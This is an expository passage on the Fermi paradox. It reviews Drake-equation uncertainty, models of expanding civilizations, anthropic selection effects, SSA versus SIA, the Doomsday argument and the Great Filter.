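Here V is the volume of suitable chemicals on a planet, *t* is the time available, and λ is how often life starts per unit of volume and time, so λVt is the expected number of times life starts on one planet. Its median is 1, which is generous, but its logarithm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The number therefore has a one-in-six chance of being below 10⁻⁵⁰ and a one-in-three chance of being below 10⁻²², which is too low for life to be likely to start even once among 10²² planets.

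They give two main reasons for such a wide range. First, life might have been able to start almost anywhere in an ocean, or only in a thin film of unusually concentrated chemicals near a source of heat, so V alone is uncertain by at least 20 orders of magnitude. Second, nobody knows how complicated the first self-copying molecule had to be. The chance of assembling a molecule at random falls exponentially with its length, from about 1 in 10³⁰ for a particular chain of 50 RNA letters to about 1 in 10⁶⁰ for a chain of 100, so even modest uncertainty about length makes λ enormously uncertain. Chemistry may offer shortcuts that make life far easier to start, but nobody has shown that it does.

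These inputs give an average of 27 million civilizations in the Galaxy, but a median of 0.32. They also give a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

### What the silence adds

These are the chances before anyone looks at the sky. Sandberg and colleagues then updated them on several versions of the Fermi observation:

| What we have failed to find | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
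|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 52% | 38% |
| A civilization at any of 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
| A civilization within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| A Type III civilization in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Permanent settlement of our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Radio silence barely changes the result. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) reaches a similar view using a model in which planets gain and lose life, intelligence and radio technology at random. It estimates the chance that a signal would have reached us in our roughly 65 years of listening. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance is below 42%. If other planets take about as long as the Earth did to produce a technological species, it falls below 6%, which means we had a more than 94% chance of hearing nothing.

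The last row is very different because it assumes that a civilization would usually spread and that we would know if it had. Sandberg and colleagues allow for a "systematic failure", such as interstellar travel being impossible. If we give that a 50% chance, the figure for the Galaxy falls from 99.6% to about two-thirds. The figure for Type III civilizations also depends on a guess that such civilizations have a 50% chance of being possible and that, if they are, any given civilization has a 1% chance of becoming one.

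### Why they are not pessimistic about our future

When evidence lowers the estimate of a product, the estimates of its most uncertain factors fall the most. In the settlement case, the median estimate for the share of planets with life drops from 0.64 to 3 × 10⁻³⁸, while the median estimate for a civilization's lifetime stays at about a million years. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct or that interstellar travel is impossible.

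This conclusion follows partly from the ranges Sandberg and colleagues chose. Their range for f_c assumes that at least one intelligent species in a hundred becomes detectable, and the Drake equation has no separate factor for Hanson's ninth step, expansion. A law of engineering that stopped nearly every civilization from leaving its star would explain the lack of settlement even if life were common, but no value in the table represents such a law. Sandberg and colleagues accept that their conclusion could change if f_c is radically uncertain, or if our uncertainty about the past steps is less than about seven orders of magnitude. Some philosophers also argue that the filter probably lies ahead, based on the self-indication assumption, which favors hypotheses with more observers like us.

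The claim that life is rare also needs qualifying. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) notes that the silence may be better evidence about how rare technological civilizations are than about how rare microbes are. Sandberg and colleagues use f_l for life that can evolve much further, which may require a genetic system as capable as ours. Their result is consistent with planets full of microbes that never evolved that far.

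### Is the origin of life really that uncertain?

The argument depends mostly on f_l, the fraction of habitable planets where life arises. Even if every other factor takes the most optimistic value in the literature, uncertainty about f_l alone gives a 41% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Since f_l can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to 0, widening its range raises the chance that we are alone without raising the maximum number of civilizations.

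A narrower range would undo much of the result. If we knew that life arises on between 1% and 100% of habitable planets, the lowest possible N in the paper's table would be 10⁻⁷. This would rule out our being alone in the observable universe by the paper's measure, and the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy would drop to about 20%.

The usual argument for a high f_l is that life appeared soon after the Earth cooled. In 2002, the astronomers Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis used this to argue that life probably arises on at least 13% of Earth-like planets that are more than about a billion years old. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) objects that they began by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Before considering any evidence, this gives only a 1 in 1,000 chance that life arises on fewer than one planet in 1,000, which is too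 confident a starting point for someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude.

The exact width of the distribution is less certain. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, reran the model and got a 48% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 26% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, instead of 52% and 38%. The difference probably comes from the units. If the standard deviation of 50 refers to natural logarithms, it is only about 22 orders of magnitude, and the model gives almost exactly their figures. Even with the uncertainty cut by more than half, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is still about one in four.

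Baak and Snoek mainly object that the model ignores our own existence. If the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe were below 0.051, the chance of even one would be less than 5%, yet we exist. When they exclude such values, the chance that we are alone falls to 32% for the Galaxy and 2.4% for the observable universe. Bostrom would reject this step because everyone who asks the question lives where intelligence arose, however rarely it arises. This dispute about selection effects affects the result more than the difference between 50 and 22 orders of magnitude.

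### Crowded or nearly empty

Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, reach a similar conclusion with hardly any biology. They begin with a thought experiment by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which someone tries to dissolve an unknown compound in many beakers of water around a laboratory. It will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none. It would dissolve in about half only if the compound were so close to the threshold of dissolving that small differences between beakers decided the outcome.

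The two astronomers apply this to places that could hold a technological civilization. New civilizations arise in empty places at one rate, and existing ones die out at another. Once the two balance, the occupied share of places is

F = λ / (1 + λ)

where λ is now the birth rate per place divided by the death rate. If λ is 1,000, civilizations occupy 99.9% of places. If it is one in 1,000, they occupy 0.1%. For between 10% and 90% of places to have one, λ must be between 1/9 and 9, which is less than two factors of ten. If λ could be anywhere within a range of 100 factors of ten, the chance of that is about 2%.

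Kipping and Lewis think we can rule out a universe crowded with technological civilizations, since we see no sign of one and the Earth itself had no civilization for almost all of its history. That leaves a universe that is nearly empty of them, or one in which λ happens to fall within a narrow range. A search of 1,000 to 10,000 stars has a good chance of success only if well over one star in 10,000 has a civilization. Life in general could still be either very rare or very common, because a universe full of microbes would look much like ours.

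A "nearly empty" Galaxy could still contain many civilizations. If one star in a million had one, there would be 100,000 of them. Solitude is likely only under the assumption that λ might be smaller than this by any number of factors of ten, each about equally probable. Kipping and Lewis give 10⁻³⁰ as a value that fits everything we know, and say it is hard to see how anything except finding another civilization could set a lower limit.

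They also describe two ways to avoid this conclusion. The Galaxy might not have reached a balance yet, because someone is colonizing it now, but colonization is so fast by astronomical standards that we would be living at an unlikely moment. Or expanding civilizations may already fill most of the universe, as Kipping's later model of spreading fronts allows, and we live in a part they haven't reached.

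### What the claim of rarity rests on

Under the ranges Sandberg and colleagues chose, we are probably rare, but for the universe as a whole that conclusion comes mostly from their prior assumptions. Even the absence of settlement raises the chance that we are alone in the observable universe only from 38% to 85%, a likelihood ratio of about 9 to 1. With the same ratio, someone who started at 1% would end at about 9%. The evidence about our own Galaxy can be much stronger, but only if civilizations usually spread. In that case, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy rises from 52% to 99.6%, a ratio of about 230 to 1. Radio silence alone gives a ratio barely above 1 to 1.

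Studying how life begins may therefore be the best way to settle the question. If researchers found an easy route in the laboratory from simple chemicals to life as capable of evolving as ours, f_l would be close to 1. The chance that we are alone in the Galaxy, before we account for the empty sky, would then fall to about 10%, and the absence of settlement would become the puzzle that Hanson described.

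## Could observers like us have seen anything else?

The strongest evidence that we are alone in the Galaxy is that nobody seems to have settled our part of it. But if an earlier transition prevents new observers from arising wherever it spreads, any new observers will find their own region unsettled, however common transitions are. It is then unclear why finding our region unsettled should count as evidence that we are alone.

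### Every observer has an untouched home

If we assume that we are ordinary, we can expect at most to be in an ordinary place among those where observers arise. We can't expect to be in a random place, which, as Ćirković points out, would almost certainly be in the empty space between galaxies. If expanding civilizations stop observers from arising, then observers arise only in places those civilizations haven't reached.

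The objection is easiest to see as a likelihood ratio. Given that we exist to look:

P(untouched home, if earlier transitions are common) = 1

P(untouched home, if there were none) = 1

The likelihood ratio is 1, so Fact A should not change anyone's mind. Similarly, a biologist whose net lets small fish escape can't conclude from a catch of only large fish that there are no small ones in the water.

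Simpson (2016) argues in *Apocalypse Now?* that life that depends on water can arise only on a planet that has some, so we can't infer from our oceans how many planets are dry. Likewise, we can't infer from living on an untouched planet how many others machines have taken. Simpson considers three kinds of self-copying probe and concludes that we should expect to see nothing in every case. Probes that move on leave no trace, quiet ones that stay would escape our notice if they were less than a few kilometers across, and ones that use up a system's resources would have prevented us from evolving.

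Kipping applies the same reasoning to the model of spreading fronts. Even if fronts have filled 99.9% or more of the universe, an infinite universe always has some gaps. Observers like us can now arise only on planets in those gaps, so it is no surprise that we live in a gap. Our existence in an untouched region is compatible with fronts having filled almost none of the universe or almost all of it.

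A given habitable planet is certain to be untouched if there were no earlier transitions, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being untouched if fronts have filled 99.9% of the universe. If we reason from these probabilities, the untouched Earth is evidence of 1,000 to 1 against such a filled universe, but if we take our existence as given, it is no evidence at all.

The objection applies to fewer cases than Simpson suggests, however, because machines could use up the asteroids and leave the Earth alone, and we would then be here to see the results. Suppose that fronts have filled 99.9% of the universe and that 1% of the systems they reach keep a living planet but lose their asteroids to industry. Out of 100,000 systems, 100 would be untouched and 999 would have a living planet and industry in the asteroid belt. If both kinds of system are equally likely to produce observers, about 91% of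 observers would see the industry. Seeing an intact asteroid belt would then count against such a universe by about 11 to 1, even if we take our existence as given. So the objection fully holds only if takeovers almost never leave a planet where intelligence could evolve, or if the machines are very hard to notice when they do.

### The prisoner and the firing squad

Philosophers have debated the same kind of reasoning in physics. The constants of nature, such as the strength of gravity, seem to lie in the narrow range that allows life, and some philosophers take this "fine-tuning" as evidence for a designer or for many universes. Schnall (2009), in *Anthropic Observation Selection Effects and the Design Argument*, describes the objection that this argument ignores a selection effect, since no living observer could have found constants that rule out life. Kipping sees a similar puzzle in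 how rarely fronts must begin for us to exist.

The philosophers John Leslie and Richard Swinburne answered the objection with a story about a prisoner who faces a firing squad, hears the shots and finds that they have all missed. Either the marksmen meant to miss, or they fired at random in the prisoner's direction. If random fire would spare the prisoner only once in 1,000 times, survival seems to be excellent evidence that the marksmen meant to miss. But a prisoner who can observe the outcome must have survived, whatever the marksmen intended. If that reasoning makes Fact A worthless as evidence, it also makes the prisoner's survival worthless as evidence, which is hard to believe.

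Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, traces the disagreement to two ways of using what we know about how we got our evidence. Let E be what we observe, I the information about how we came to observe it, and H a hypothesis. We can treat I as background and compare hypotheses by

P(E | H and I)

or treat it as further evidence and compare them by

P(E and I | H)

The vertical bar means "given". For the prisoner, I is the fact of being alive to make the observation. If I is treated as background, E is certain on both hypotheses, but if I is treated as evidence, it favors a deliberate miss by 1,000 to 1.

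Sober, who used the fishing example, treats all information about the process of observation as background. Kotzen objects that this sets no clear limit on which facts to include. Suppose a net that can hold fish of any size brings up a large one. One fact about this process is that it produced a large fish. If that fact is also background, the catch was certain and can't be evidence for anything, and the same would be true of every other observation. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg has suggested that only facts about what one could not have observed should count as background. Kotzen thinks it is better not to treat any information about the process as background.

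Sober's view faces another difficulty if a spectator watches the execution. The spectator could have seen the prisoner die, so the spectator can treat the prisoner's survival as evidence. On Sober's view the prisoner cannot, even though both have just seen the same thing. Kotzen finds this difference implausible.

Kotzen argues that our existence can be evidence about how humans evolved even though, unlike the prisoner, who was alive before the shots, we did not exist beforehand. In Kotzen's example, doctors either stored a fertilized egg carefully or threw it around the laboratory, which would probably have destroyed it. The person who grew from that egg has good reason to think the doctors stored it carefully, even though that person would not exist if it had been destroyed. Anyone who denies this must accept that one's own existence can never be evidence for anything.

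The two methods agree whenever I is equally likely under each hypothesis. Taking the net as background therefore works in the ordinary fishing case, where the fish in the lake don't affect the mesh. Kotzen imagines a different case, in which an assistant knows what is in the lake and hands over a wide-meshed net only if most of the fish are large. Being given that net is evidence that most of the fish are large, though the catch adds no further evidence.

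Our existence is more like the assistant's choice than an ordinary net, because takeovers reduce the chance that a given planet produces observers. So on Kotzen's view, our existence can be evidence about how common takeovers are. But the firing squad example has only one prisoner, while the universe has an enormous number of planets. If a million prisoners each faced random fire, about 1,000 would survive. We would learn nothing from hearing that somebody had survived, but we might learn a lot from hearing that a particular prisoner, chosen in advance, had survived.

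The ratio therefore depends heavily on what we count as evidence. In a large enough universe, somebody is practically certain to exist in a gap, so the existence of such an observer gives a ratio of 1 to 1. The existence of observers on Earth in particular can give 1,000 to 1 in the example above. That figure assumes that life arises equally easily on both hypotheses, but transitions may be common precisely because life arises easily. The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions, two general rules for how to count one's own existence as evidence, give different results here.

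Philosophers also still disagree about selection bias in fine-tuning arguments in physics. In *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, Fumagalli (2025) considers five main objections to these arguments, including selection bias, and rejects them all. Fumagalli argues that our existence implies that the physical constants allow life, but not that life requires them to lie in such a narrow range.

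### What we could see from a gap

An observer on an untouched planet may still see a distant galaxy that somebody has taken over, so our existence did not guarantee an empty sky. Let *q* be the chance that an observer in an untouched region would see at least one taken-over region if transitions are common. (Verendel and Häggström use *q* differently.) The probability of seeing none is then 1 − *q* if transitions are common and 1 if there have been no transitions, so seeing none multiplies the odds of common transitions versus no transitions by 1 − *q*. The calculation takes our existence as given, so people on both sides of the firing-squad debate can accept it.

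How large *q* is depends mainly on how fast the fronts travel. Light from an expansion that began a time *t* ago has reached us if it began within a distance *ct*. The front itself has reached us if it began within the shorter distance *vt*, where *v* is its speed. We can see it and still be here only if it began somewhere between these distances. (The expansion of the universe stretches both distances in the same proportion.)

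On a diagram of space and time, the events whose light could have reached us by now form a cone, called our past light cone. The events from which a front could have reached us form a narrower cone inside it. No expansion can have begun in the inner cone, or we would not exist. The part outside the inner cone makes up a share

1 − (v/c)³

of the volume from which light could have reached us. That is 99.9% for fronts at 0.1c, 27% at 0.9c and 3% at 0.99c.

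Slow and fast expansions also differ in how much warning they would give us. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, light from an expansion that began a billion light-years away arrives nine billion years before a front moving at 0.1c. The interval is about 110 million years at 0.9c and about ten million at 0.99c.

To find *q*, we also need to know how many expansions there are. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, give the average number that would be visible. In terms of X, the number of times that we would expect our galaxy to have been taken, their formula becomes

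E = X (c³/v³ − 1)

where E now stands for the number of visible expansions. If expansions begin at random and independently, an empty inner cone makes no difference to how many begin in the rest of the light cone. The chance of seeing none is therefore

1 − q = exp(−E)

These are the results for a universe that is half full (X = 0.69) and one that is 99.9% full (X = 6.9), if we would recognize every overtaken region as soon as its light arrived:

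| Front speed | Visible expansions, half full | Chance of seeing none, half full | Chance of seeing none, 99.9% full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 690 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 0.5c | 4.9 | 0.8% | Practically zero |
| 0.9c | 0.26 | 77% | 8% |
| 0.99c | 0.02 | 98% | 81% |

An empty sky would be overwhelming evidence against even a half-full universe if fronts were slow, but only weak evidence against an almost completely full one if they moved at 0.99c. A delay before visible engineering makes fast fronts even harder to see. Without the delay, *q* in Olson's example of fronts at 0.94c would be about 60% instead of 2.5%.

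In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it plausible, as Hanson's model assumes, that a civilization serious about spreading would reach the technological limits set by physics within about ten million years. From outside, it would look like a sphere growing at nearly the speed of light. We could detect it only between the arrival of its light and the arrival of the sphere, so it is not surprising that we don't live in that short interval. But nobody knows whether machines can survive such speeds for millions of years. If the practical limit is closer to 0.1c, this no longer explains why we see no such civilizations.

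The table also overstates what astronomers could detect, because they could not recognize every overtaken region. Olson and Ord leave open what share of expansions existing data would have revealed. The 2015 survey of about 100,000 galaxies gives a rough idea. At the density Kipping uses, that many galaxies would fill a ball about 440 million light-years in radius. By a rough calculation with his model, if fronts moving at 0.1c had filled half the universe, an observer in a gap would have about a 30% chance of finding a ball of that size untouched. If fronts at the same speed had filled 99.9% of the universe, the chance would be a few in a million. In a half-full universe with fronts at 0.9c, it would be about 99%. All three figures assume that civilizations use most of the starlight in the galaxies they overtake.

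### What silence suggests about speed

Olson and Ord used the self-indication assumption to work out what we could infer from an empty sky about how fast fronts can travel. Slower fronts leave more room for observers like us, so many more civilizations can reach our stage before the universe fills up. If the rate at which civilizations arise could lie almost anywhere within many orders of magnitude, this effect multiplies the weight of each possible speed v by 1/v³.

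In their example, someone considers top practical expansion speeds of 0.1c and 0.9c equally likely. The slower speed leaves room for about 730 times as many civilizations at our stage, so this person should become 99.9% confident in it. But with that many civilizations and slow fronts, a great many expansions should be visible. If a perfect survey found none, the person's confidence in the slower speed should return to exactly 50%.

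Real surveys are not perfect. If a survey would recognize a share F of the visible expansions and finds none, the weight of each speed becomes

1 / [v³ + F(1 − v³)]

with *v* as a fraction of the speed of light. If F is 1%, the person should still be 98.5% confident in the slower speed. At 10%, confidence falls to 88%. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption should therefore expect fronts to be slow unless astronomers can show that they would have noticed a large share of the visible expansions.

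Olson and Ord also estimated the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand. The self-indication assumption lowers this estimate too, because civilizations that seldom expand leave more room for others. Seeing no expanding civilizations doesn't reverse the change, since it could equally mean that few civilizations ever reached our stage. Only starting to expand ourselves would restore the original estimate.

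The prediction about speed is at least partly testable. If it is right, projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, designed to send small probes to the stars at 0.2c, should run into unexpected difficulties. If much higher speeds prove practical, something is wrong with the model or with the self-indication assumption, and the low estimate of our chances of expanding also loses its support.

### The anthropic shadow

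A takeover is one of many disasters that would have left nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that people who estimate such dangers from the Earth's past will therefore underestimate them. They called the histories we could not have observed the "anthropic shadow". The EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* page lists their paper and several later criticisms.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had already made a similar argument about the impact that helped kill the dinosaurs about 65 million years ago. A much smaller impact might not have cleared the way for humans, and a much larger one might have left nothing for them to evolve from. So any such disaster in our past had to be about the right size. The paper proposes an "anthropic overconfidence parameter" to measure how far this selection effect can mislead us.

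For example, suppose a disaster strikes half of all planets, and observers later evolve on 10% of the planets it strikes and, for simplicity, on every planet that escapes. Out of 1,000 planets, the 500 that escape all have observers, and so do 50 of the 500 that are struck. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, have the disaster in their past. Observers who estimated the risk from how often inhabited planets had suffered the disaster would get 9% instead of 50%. If the disaster always prevented observers from evolving, none would find it in their past.

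*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* applies this to disasters that could destroy a planet or more. One is a change in the lowest energy state of empty space, which would spread at the speed of light. No light could arrive ahead of it, so *q* would be zero, the extreme case of a fast front. The paper argues that the Earth's long survival doesn't show that such disasters are rare, so it looks at when the Earth formed instead. If the disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before one struck. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters happen less than about once in a billion years.

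Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that these unobservable histories bias estimates based on the historical record. Comparing the 1,000 planets in the dangerous universe with 1,000 in a safe one, where the disaster never happens and every planet has observers, shows how both sides can seem right. If we take our existence as given, a clean record has a probability of 91% in the dangerous universe and 100% in the safe one, a ratio of only 1.1 to 1 in favor of safety. But if we count our existence as evidence, we should compare the number of planets that have both observers and a clean record, which is 500 in the dangerous universe and 1,000 in the safe one, a ratio of 2 to 1. Someone watching the Earth from outside would get the same ratio from seeing that no disaster had happened, so counting our existence as evidence removes the bias.

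The same choice determines what we can learn from the Earth's own history. If takeovers reached a typical planet once every billion years, the Earth would have had about a 1% chance of escaping for 4.5 billion years. If we count this particular planet's survival as evidence, it favors the hypothesis that takeovers never happen over the hypothesis that they happen at that rate by about 90 to 1. But we learn nothing from its survival if we take it as given, and then we can't rule out a takeover in the next billion years.

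Some dangers leave records that don't depend on our survival. The Moon collects craters whether or not anyone is alive on Earth, so we can use them to estimate how often large objects strike. We can use distant galaxies in the same way to estimate how often takeovers happen, but only if a takeover spreads slowly enough for us to see it before it reaches us.

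## What does our own existence tell us about how common civilizations are?

Earth is untouched by other civilizations, which is evidence against a universe with many of them. How strong that evidence is depends on whether our own existence is also evidence, and of what. The two rules for deciding this give very different estimates of how many civilizations there are.

### Two rules

Bostrom (2002) named and stated both rules in *Anthropic Bias*. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist, at any time, in your reference class, meaning the observers you count as your own kind. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is a reason to favor hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number, other things being equal.

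Bostrom supports SSA with a thought experiment about a dungeon of 100 cells, each holding one prisoner. The outsides of 90 cells are blue and the other 10 are red. A prisoner who knows this but can't see the outside of their cell should be 90% sure that it is blue. If everyone bets on blue, 90 of the 100 win. How the prisoners got there makes no difference, so SSA doesn't require that anyone picked us at random.

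The dungeon has a known number of prisoners. The two rules come apart when hypotheses disagree about how many observers there are. Suppose that on some hypothesis our reference class has M members, and that *m* of them have exactly the evidence we have. To apply SSA, we multiply the prior probability of the hypothesis by the chance that a random member of the class would have our evidence:

SSA weight = prior × m/M

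Bostrom treats SIA as an addition to SSA that first multiplies the prior by M. The two Ms cancel, which leaves

SIA weight = prior × m

So under SIA it doesn't matter how we draw the reference class, as long as it includes everyone with our evidence.

Suppose we consider two worlds equally likely. World 1 has one civilization, and World 2 has a thousand. Every civilization is the same size and at our stage, and none can detect the others, so everyone in either world has evidence like ours. Under SSA, m/M is therefore 1 in both worlds, and the odds stay even. Under SIA, the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favor of World 2, because it has a thousand times as many observers in our position.

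Under SSA, our existence does count against any hypothesis that makes it unlikely that observers would exist anywhere. Baak and Snoek relied on a similar idea when they excluded low values from the Drake equation, but they applied it to the observable universe. Bostrom applies it to the whole cosmos, which may be far larger, so life could be much rarer than Baak and Snoek allow.

### The presumptuous philosopher

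Bostrom rejects SIA, largely because of another thought experiment. In it, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates they consider equally plausible. One theory implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the larger universe a trillion times more likely.

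Even the experiment's result would hardly change the philosopher's mind. If it favored the smaller universe by a billion to one, SIA would still leave the larger one ahead by 1,000 to 1. And if one theory implied infinitely many observers and the other a finite number, SIA would make us certain of the infinite one before we made any astronomical observations.

There is a betting argument for SIA, much like the one for SSA in the dungeon. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands tails and two people if it lands heads. Over 100 tosses, it would create about 150 people, 100 of them after heads. If everyone bet on heads, two-thirds would win, which matches the probability SIA gives to heads.

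Bostrom replies that you are a sample of the observers who actually exist, not of all the observers who might have existed. SIA would be correct if a messenger had chosen a possible person at random, checked whether that person existed, and reported back. But you could never have received the report that you don't exist. Philosophers disagree about the same point in the firing squad case, and Kotzen's example of the person who grew from a fertilized egg is a problem for Bostrom here too.

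*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies the philosopher's reasoning to the hypothesis that life can travel between stars. Even if life hardly ever starts, a universe where it can spread this way might have a billion times as many civilizations as one where it can't. Under SIA, we should therefore expect to live in a universe where life spreads. Our Galaxy would then have many living planets, which would make the silence harder to explain.

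### The Doomsday argument

SSA has an awkward consequence of its own, which the physicist Brandon Carter seems to have noticed first. The philosopher John Leslie published a clear version of it in 1989. About 60 billion humans have lived so far, by Bostrom's count. Suppose the total number who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that we give the smaller total a probability of 5% based on what we know about wars, asteroids and other such risks.

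If all humans are in our reference class, exactly one of them has any given place in the order of births. The chance of having ours is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large. This favors the small total by 1,000 to 1, so the odds become

(0.05 × 1,000) : 0.95 ≈ 53 : 1

The probability that humanity ends fairly early has gone from 5% to about 98%, and we have learned nothing new about any danger.

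Bostrom thinks the argument fails, but that most quick objections to it are wrong. One such objection is that a Cro-Magnon who used the argument would have been badly mistaken. But if all humans guessed that they were not among the first tenth of humans ever to live, 90% of them would be right, and the Cro-Magnon would be among the 10% who were wrong.

SIA exactly cancels the Doomsday argument. The larger total means 1,000 times as many observers, so SIA multiplies its odds by 1,000, and the Doomsday argument then divides them by 1,000. This returns us to the 5% we started with. Bostrom thinks this may be the strongest point in SIA's favor.

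The argument changes if other civilizations exist. If we knew what share of them grow large and what share stay small, we could learn nothing more about our own future from our place in the order of births. Large civilizations contain most of the observers, so we would be more likely to belong to one, and this would exactly offset the low chance of being born so early in it. If we don't know the shares, the argument raises our estimate of how many species die out early, which bears directly on why we see no signs of other civilizations.

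Simpson claims that the Doomsday argument works under both rules. Imagine a million balls divided equally among an unknown number of urns and numbered from 1 in each urn. You mix all the balls, draw one, and find the number 20. There were probably many urns, each holding at least 20 balls but not a great many more, because if there were only a few huge urns, hardly any balls would have the number 20. This holds for any total number of balls, so a preference for larger totals makes no difference. Treating observers as balls and civilizations as urns, Simpson estimates the risk of a global catastrophe at about 0.2% a year, or 18% over a century.

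The result assumes that the total number of observers doesn't depend on how large civilizations grow. With a fixed total, larger civilizations mean fewer civilizations, and so fewer people with our place in the order of births. It seems more natural to suppose that the number of civilizations depends on planets and biology, and that there are more observers if civilizations last longer. In that case, the same number of people have our place in the order however long civilizations last, and SIA cancels the Doomsday argument as before.

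### Who belongs in the reference class?

To use SSA, you also have to decide who or what you could have been. Suppose the coin-tossing machine always puts a man in Room 1 and, if the coin lands heads, also puts something in Room 2. You find that you are the man in Room 1. If heads would have put a rock in Room 2, you have learned nothing about the coin, because you could not have been a rock. If heads would have put another man there, then under SSA tails is now twice as likely as heads.

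Bostrom excludes rocks, books and bacteria from the reference class, but finds it unclear what to do about chimpanzees, Neanderthals, people who can't follow the argument, and superintelligent computers. The computers matter a great deal because an intelligence transition might produce vastly more machine minds than there have ever been humans. If they belong in our reference class, it is surprising under SSA that we aren't among them, which makes it less likely that such transitions are common. Otherwise, we can't infer anything about their number from the fact that we are human.

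Simpson considers this ambiguity harmless as long as we don't choose the class to suit the answer. Someone from 56° north can ask how many Scots, Britons or Europeans were born farther south. In each case, that number is a reasonable estimate of how many were born farther north. But someone who counts only from a boundary just south of their birthplace will find few births in between, and may wrongly conclude that there were few farther north. Similarly, the small number of births since the invention of nuclear weapons is no sign that the end is near. We know only past events, so we can always find a recent one to count from.

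### Do technological species die young?

In *Implication of our technological species being first and early* (2017), the retired astrophysicist Daniel Whitmire starts from the fact that humans have had technology for only about a century. If we are typical of all the technological species that exist now, he argues, then most of the others are young too, which suggests that such species don't last. He used to draw a different conclusion from the same fact, telling students that humans must be "the dumbest guys in the galaxy" because others could have had technology for millions of years.

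*The implications of cosmic silence* (Whitby, 2017) describes Whitmire's estimate of how long a typical technological species lasts. Whitmire defines a technological species as a biological one that has electronic devices and can significantly alter its planet, so we have been one for about 100 years. If our age lies in the middle 95% of a bell curve, the typical technological species lasts up to about 200 years. Whitmire raises this to roughly 500 years because ages can't be negative but have no upper limit.

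Under SSA, our youth as a technological species can be strong evidence that such species are short-lived. Suppose a new one arises somewhere in the Galaxy every 100 years. If each lasts 500 years, five exist at any time, and if each lasts a million years, 10,000 do. Either way, only one of them is less than a century old. A random species therefore has a 1 in 5 chance of being that young in the first case and a 1 in 10,000 chance in the second, so our youth favors short lives by 2,000 to 1. Even someone who began 99% sure that species last a million years should end up about 95% sure that they last only 500.

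Under SIA, our youth is no evidence at all, because there is one species in our position either way.

Whitmire also infers that a technological species' extinction usually destroys its planet's biosphere. We are the first technological species on Earth, as far as we know, and the Earth should stay habitable for animals for at least another billion years. Whitmire estimates that this leaves time for up to 23 more such species to evolve. If planets usually produced 24 in a row, only one species in 24 would be the first on its planet. Our being first therefore favors one species per planet over 24, but by at most 24 to 1. We would also expect to be first if the first species usually survives and prevents another from evolving. Whitmire therefore also needs the argument from our youth to conclude that the biosphere dies.

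That argument depends on the reference class. If we compare ourselves only with species that are also in their first few centuries of technology, we are certain to be young, so our youth is no evidence of how long such species last. Whitmire's class has a boundary we crossed about 100 years ago, so Simpson's warning about recent landmarks applies to it. The class also leaves out machines. If most civilizations became machine civilizations within 500 years and then lasted a billion years, the biological species in the class would be just as young, even if none had died out.

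### Is the filter ahead of us?

SIA leads to a gloomy conclusion by another route. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, applied it to the Great Filter. The filter may lie before our stage or after it, and the sky would look the same in both cases. But if it lies after, many more civilizations reach our stage. Here are two possibilities for every million planets:

| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
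| Civilizations that reach our stage | 1 | 100,000 |
| Civilizations that go on to expand | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a civilization at our stage expands | 100% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Weight under SSA, if only people at our stage count | 1 | 1 |
| Weight under SIA | 1 | 100,000 |

If we start with even odds that the filter is early or late, SIA raises the probability that it is late to 99.999%. Our chance of expanding, averaged over both possibilities, falls from about 50% to 1 in 50,000. *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* at first argued that this reasoning contained a mistake, but later withdrew the objection and accepted the reasoning.

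Rejecting SIA may not avoid the conclusion that the filter is probably late. Suppose we use SSA and include the descendants of expanding civilizations in our reference class. If an expanding civilization eventually has a billion times as many people as one at our stage, people at our stage make up a billionth of all observers when the filter is early and about a ten-thousandth when it is late. Being at our stage then favors a late filter by almost exactly 100,000 to 1, the same as under SIA. Grace later compared SSA with two other rules in a study whose abstract appears in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015). The other two always implied a greater risk of extinction than people had thought, while the result under SSA varied with the parameters.

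The weakest step in Grace's argument is the one from a late filter to extinction. The argument supports any explanation in which many civilizations reach our stage and then fail to spread. They might all die out, but they might also survive at home for a billion years because no machine can survive a trip between stars. The argument also has the presumptuous philosopher's problem, because it can outweigh prior evidence of 99,999 to 1 that civilizations like ours usually get through the filter, even though no one has found another civilization.

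### A universe about half full

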